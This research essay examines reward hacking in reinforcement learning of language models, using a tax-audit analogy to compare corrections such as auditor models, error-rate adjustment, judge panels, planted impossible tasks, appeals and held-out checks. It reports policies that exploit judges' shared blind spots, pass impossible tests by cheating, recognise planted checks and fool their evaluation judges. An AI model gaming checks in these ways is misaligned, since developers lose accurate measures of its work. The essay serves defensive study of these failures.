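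A policy in training would respond to a missed error much as these taxpayers may have done, because the filing is still rewarded. But one audit can change a person's behaviour for years, and people can respond to a warning letter without being audited. A policy learns about fines only from the rewards it receives, unless the developer describes them in its instructions.

These field studies don't settle whether certainty matters more than severity. Most compare people who were audited with people who were not, and none varies the audit rate and the fine while keeping the expected fine constant.

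### When the auditor is also learning

So far the auditor has followed a fixed rule. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor that is also a model, trained on its own rewards. A second model, the solver, produces the work.

Suppose the solver gains $g$ from a bad answer and loses $L$ if an audit catches it. Bad answers stop paying when the audit rate reaches $g/L$. The auditor earns $c$ for catching a bad answer, pays $k$ for each audit, and loses $w$ if it audits a good one. If a share $h$ of answers is good, an audit earns on average

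$$(1-h)c - hw - k$$

Auditing stops paying when $h$ reaches $(c-k)/(c+w)$. With $c=1$, $k=0.1$ and $w=0.5$, that happens when 60 per cent of answers are good.

The solver's fine, $L$, doesn't appear in that expression. If $g$ is 0.2, doubling $L$ from 1 to 2 lowers the audit rate at which the two sides balance from 20 to 10 per cent, but the share of good answers stays at 60 per cent. The heavier fine makes the solver more careful at first, which leaves the auditor with less to catch, so it audits less. To get more good answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from 1 to 5 raises the share of good answers at the balance to 89 per cent. Models in training don't necessarily settle at this balance, so it shows the direction of the incentives but doesn't predict the outcome.

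Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter programming model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either stayed silent or wrote a test it expected the program to fail. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved, but the auditor almost stopped writing tests. In a check partway through training, it stayed silent 99.7 per cent of the time.

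The researchers then let a controller switch among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced the best results on separate problems. Wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent of all attempts, but stayed near 60 per cent under fixed rewards. Much of the drop came from the solver declining to answer, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to attempt those problems, 86 per cent of its programs failed, compared with 58 per cent across all problems.

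On a separate set of harder problems, the solver wrote fewer wrong programs than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The experiment could run every program against a set of tests, but institutions often have to rely on audits that pass some bad work and fail some good work. Agarwal and colleagues show that fines on honest work weaken deterrence, so a fine's deterrent effect is proportional to the audit's Youden's index, which is the share of bad answers it catches minus the share of good answers it wrongly fails. An audit that catches 50 per cent of bad answers and wrongly fails 20 per cent of good ones has an index of 0.3, so the fine has to be more than three times as large as with a perfect audit to deter equally well.

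To stop an auditor from flagging nothing, they propose having a more reliable judge check every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The system would choose that share after both models had acted and would hide the choice from them. An auditor that never flagged anything could then lose points whenever the judge found an error it had let through.

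## Other ways to correct the reward

Researchers have trained models using rewards adjusted for known error rates, panels of judges, and partial credit for admitting uncertainty. They have used planted errors and independent checks mainly to measure what goes wrong. Rewarding models for much later outcomes and letting them appeal against impossible tasks are still proposals.

### Adjusting for known error rates

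If a developer knows how often a gate accepts correct and incorrect work, it can rescale the reward so that the gate's errors cancel out on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use a correction that amounts to

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-f}{a-f} = \frac{r-f}{J}$$

where $r$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Incorrect work earns $f$ on average before the correction, so it averages 0 afterwards. Correct work earns $a$ before and averages 1 afterwards.

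At the example tax office, $a$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.28, so an accepted filing would earn 1.07 and a refused one −0.42. Incorrect filings average zero as a group, but those with ordinary errors average −0.12, while those with hidden errors earn 1.07 every time, slightly more than honest filings earn on average. The formula only rescales and shifts the reward, so whatever the office accepts most often still earns the most.

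Updating the rates during training would not help. Once nearly all incorrect filings contain hidden errors, $f$ is close to 1 and $J$ is −0.05. An accepted filing would then earn 0 and a refused one would earn 20, so training would favour ordinary errors, which the office refuses most often. El Mansouri and colleagues assume that $J$ stays positive.

Standard group-relative training also cancels the correction, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The researchers therefore changed or dropped that division. Without it, a correction based on a single pair of rates divides every advantage by $J$. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but doesn't change which outputs get higher rewards.

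Correcting the reward for a gate's error rates can help when the errors are close to random. In one experiment, researchers estimated a judge's error rates by taking a fifth of a set of mathematics problems, altering the numbers in half of the correct answers and counting the judge's mistakes. One judge accepted 2 per cent of the altered answers but refused 39 per cent of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points or less. An answer with altered numbers may also look nothing like the errors that a policy learns to make.

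Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a related correction on wrong answer keys, where the errors depended on the question. The correction did not consistently improve results, even when they supplied the true error rates. But when they corrected 372 faulty questions in a sample of 600 database questions, models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tried error-rate correction on false acceptances that a model could exploit.

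### Adding a second gate

A developer can instead reward only work that two offices both accept. Suppose the second office decides independently and is as strict as the first with correct filings and ordinary errors. The result then depends on how the second office treats hidden errors.

| Share accepted | Correct | Ordinary errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | 95% | 20% | 100% |
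| Second office catches half the hidden errors | 90.25% | 4% | 50% |
| Second office has the same blind spot | 90.25% | 4% | 100% |

If the second office catches half the hidden errors, honest work passes far more often than work with hidden errors, and training favours it. Catching 10 per cent would be enough. If the second office misses the same errors as the first, it makes matters worse, because it rejects more honest work without catching any more hidden errors. Under the repeated selection described earlier, hidden errors would then become as common as correct filings after about 44 rounds instead of 88.

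The result also depends on how the second office catches half of the hidden errors. If each error has an even chance of detection, honest filings prevail. But if half the hidden errors are invented gifts, which the office always detects, and half are invented supplies, which it never detects, the model can still earn a reward every time by inventing supplies. After about 51 rounds, those filings would be as common as correct ones.

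AI judges often share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would have been expected to share less than one such failure. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

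Choosing more accurate judges doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that each err on 8 per cent of pairs would both err on 0.64 per cent of pairs if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8 per cent at that correlation.

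*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, which would favour mixing developers. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, at a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of 11 did slightly worse than the three leading models alone. A different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper alternative tended to make the same mistakes.

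These studies measured judges on fixed sets of questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) instead trained a model, using the average score from four judges as the reward. The model's accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. In an average, one judge's high score can offset another's low score, so requiring all four to approve might have worked better, but not if all four missed the same errors.

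A second approval check is more likely to help if it uses different evidence from the first. Two examiners who read the same tax return will both miss a made-up donation that is described well, but an examiner who asks the charity about it probably won't.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer could base the reward on later outcomes instead of the examiner's decision. The model would be rewarded for a tax return if no error came to light within three years, and for a drug application if patients lived longer. This can expose errors that every examiner missed, including some loopholes if the developer measures the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

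Most outcomes never become known, though. If the example office audits 0.4 per cent of the 883 filings it accepts, the developer learns the outcome of only three or four. The developer could treat the others as successes, but then a filing with a hidden error would keep its reward at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Hidden errors would match correct filings after about 95 rounds instead of 88, and each round would take three years. If the developer used only the audited filings, it would have very few examples, mostly ones that had looked suspicious.

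Delay also makes the lessons less relevant. By the time the results arrive, the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote the returns, and the new one may make different mistakes. A simulated examiner trained on past outcomes would avoid the wait, but the model being trained could exploit the simulation.

Later outcomes are therefore most useful where they arrive quickly and for nearly every submission, as with code that either keeps working or fails within days. Gupta and Joshi list ten families of correction, none of which involves waiting to see whether an institution's work succeeds or fails.

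### Planting known errors

During training, a developer can periodically submit work it knows to be wrong to check whether the gate's false-acceptance rate is changing. This repeats the covert test described earlier.

A fixed set of planted errors would miss the most important change, which is the rise in the false-acceptance rate for the model's own filings. Suppose the developer plants 90 filings with ordinary errors and ten with hidden ones in every round. The example office will always accept 28 of them, because its treatment of each kind never changes, even as the rate for the model's filings rises to 99 per cent by round 4. The developer therefore needs to make new test cases from the model's recent work, for example by adding an invented expense to one of its correct returns. This is easy with a simulated examiner, but sending false returns to a real tax authority would require its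 cooperation.

Another method is to plant a task that nobody can complete honestly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses programming tasks in which one expected result is wrong or two tests contradict each other. A correct program cannot pass, so any pass counts as a hack. The tasks need checking, because the researchers left out 120 of the 696 altered tasks in one set due to broken test files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar approach with planted flaws, and warns that a weak model may trigger one by accident. Both papers used their methods to evaluate models, and the second leaves use in training to future work.

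Checks before training can show which problems are likely to produce false rewards. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with later false rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards.

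Knowing how easily a judge is fooled isn't enough to predict which errors a policy will exploit. In an earlier case described in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), policies didn't exploit a judge that failed many probes, but they did exploit a more accurate judge built from it. The researchers therefore examined both the judge and the policy before training. Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the resulting scores predicted which loophole a small model would exploit first.

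If the developer trains the model on planted tasks, it must not reward the model for passing the impossible ones, because that will teach the model to cheat. Penalising those passes is also risky, because the model may learn to recognise planted tasks and behave well only on those.

### Letting the model appeal or admit doubt

When a task is impossible, cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. A developer could let the model stop and appeal, with evidence that is quick to check, such as a directory listing that shows a required file is missing. A separate checker would decide clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a stronger checker or a person. If the appeal succeeded, the developer would drop the task or give the model some credit.

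The model could also state the probability, $p$, that its appeal will succeed, and receive a score of

$$-(p-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average score is highest when $p$ equals the true chance of success, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Honest probabilities don't prevent needless appeals, however. Suppose the model has a chance $s$ of earning the usual point on a hard but possible task, and a successful appeal earns $h$. If the checker wrongly upholds a false appeal with probability $u$, and a failed appeal costs $c$ but lets the model continue, then a false appeal pays when

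$$u(h-s) > (1-u)c$$

With $s=0.2$, $h=0.5$ and $u=0.1$, the penalty for a failed appeal must be at least 0.033 points to remove the incentive for false appeals. With no penalty, false appeals raise the model's expected reward however rarely the checker makes a mistake. A very high penalty would discourage genuine appeals too, so the developer could plant impossible tasks and penalise the model for not reporting them.

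A simpler correction is to give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in training. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions, scoring 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of acceptance was above half. A lenient judge gave the models little reason to admit doubt. After training against it, the Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

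A strict judge caused the opposite problem. It rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and Llama then answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of those it had known before training. When the researchers blocked that response, Llama gave the right capital 94 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five judges was about as harmful, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. On one set of questions, the answer key rejected more than a third of correct answers, and four of six runs with the Qwen model ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

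The credit for admitting doubt must therefore be lower than the average reward for honest work. Half a point might suit a tax office that accepts 95 per cent of correct filings. At a journal that accepts a fifth of sound papers, the same credit would teach the model never to submit one. It also would not deter work with hidden errors, which earns a full point whenever the institution accepts it.

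### Keeping one check out of training

A developer can also keep an accurate check separate from the reward and use it only to measure correctness. Moya and colleagues explain why the training record can't measure it. A verifier could give identical verdicts in two cases, one where all the accepted answers are correct and one where some are wrong. The prompts, answers and rewards would be the same in both, so no analysis of them could tell the cases apart. In their experiment, a small model had to replace a series of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

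Even a small independent check can reveal a growing problem if it is able to catch the error. In the earlier example of repeated selection, a thorough check of 60 random filings would find, on average, fewer than one hidden error in round 4 and seven or eight in round 50.

A check on the reward must not share its faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that when a stronger grader issued the reward, a separate panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of the newly credited medical criteria, and this share did not trend upward. But according to Gupta and Joshi, judges who didn't use the criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The panel had used the same criteria as the grader, so it could not reveal that the criteria were a poor guide to quality. Gupta and Joshi also describe policies that fooled both the judges that had trained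 them and the supposedly reliable judge used to measure their true quality.

A check also loses its independence if the developer tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on it. Using the check directly in training can reduce exploitation, but it may have to be used often. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, switching to an accurate verifier every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing collapse required the accurate verifier every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger. A developer that uses its best check in training needs another one, kept out of training, to find out whether the model has improved.
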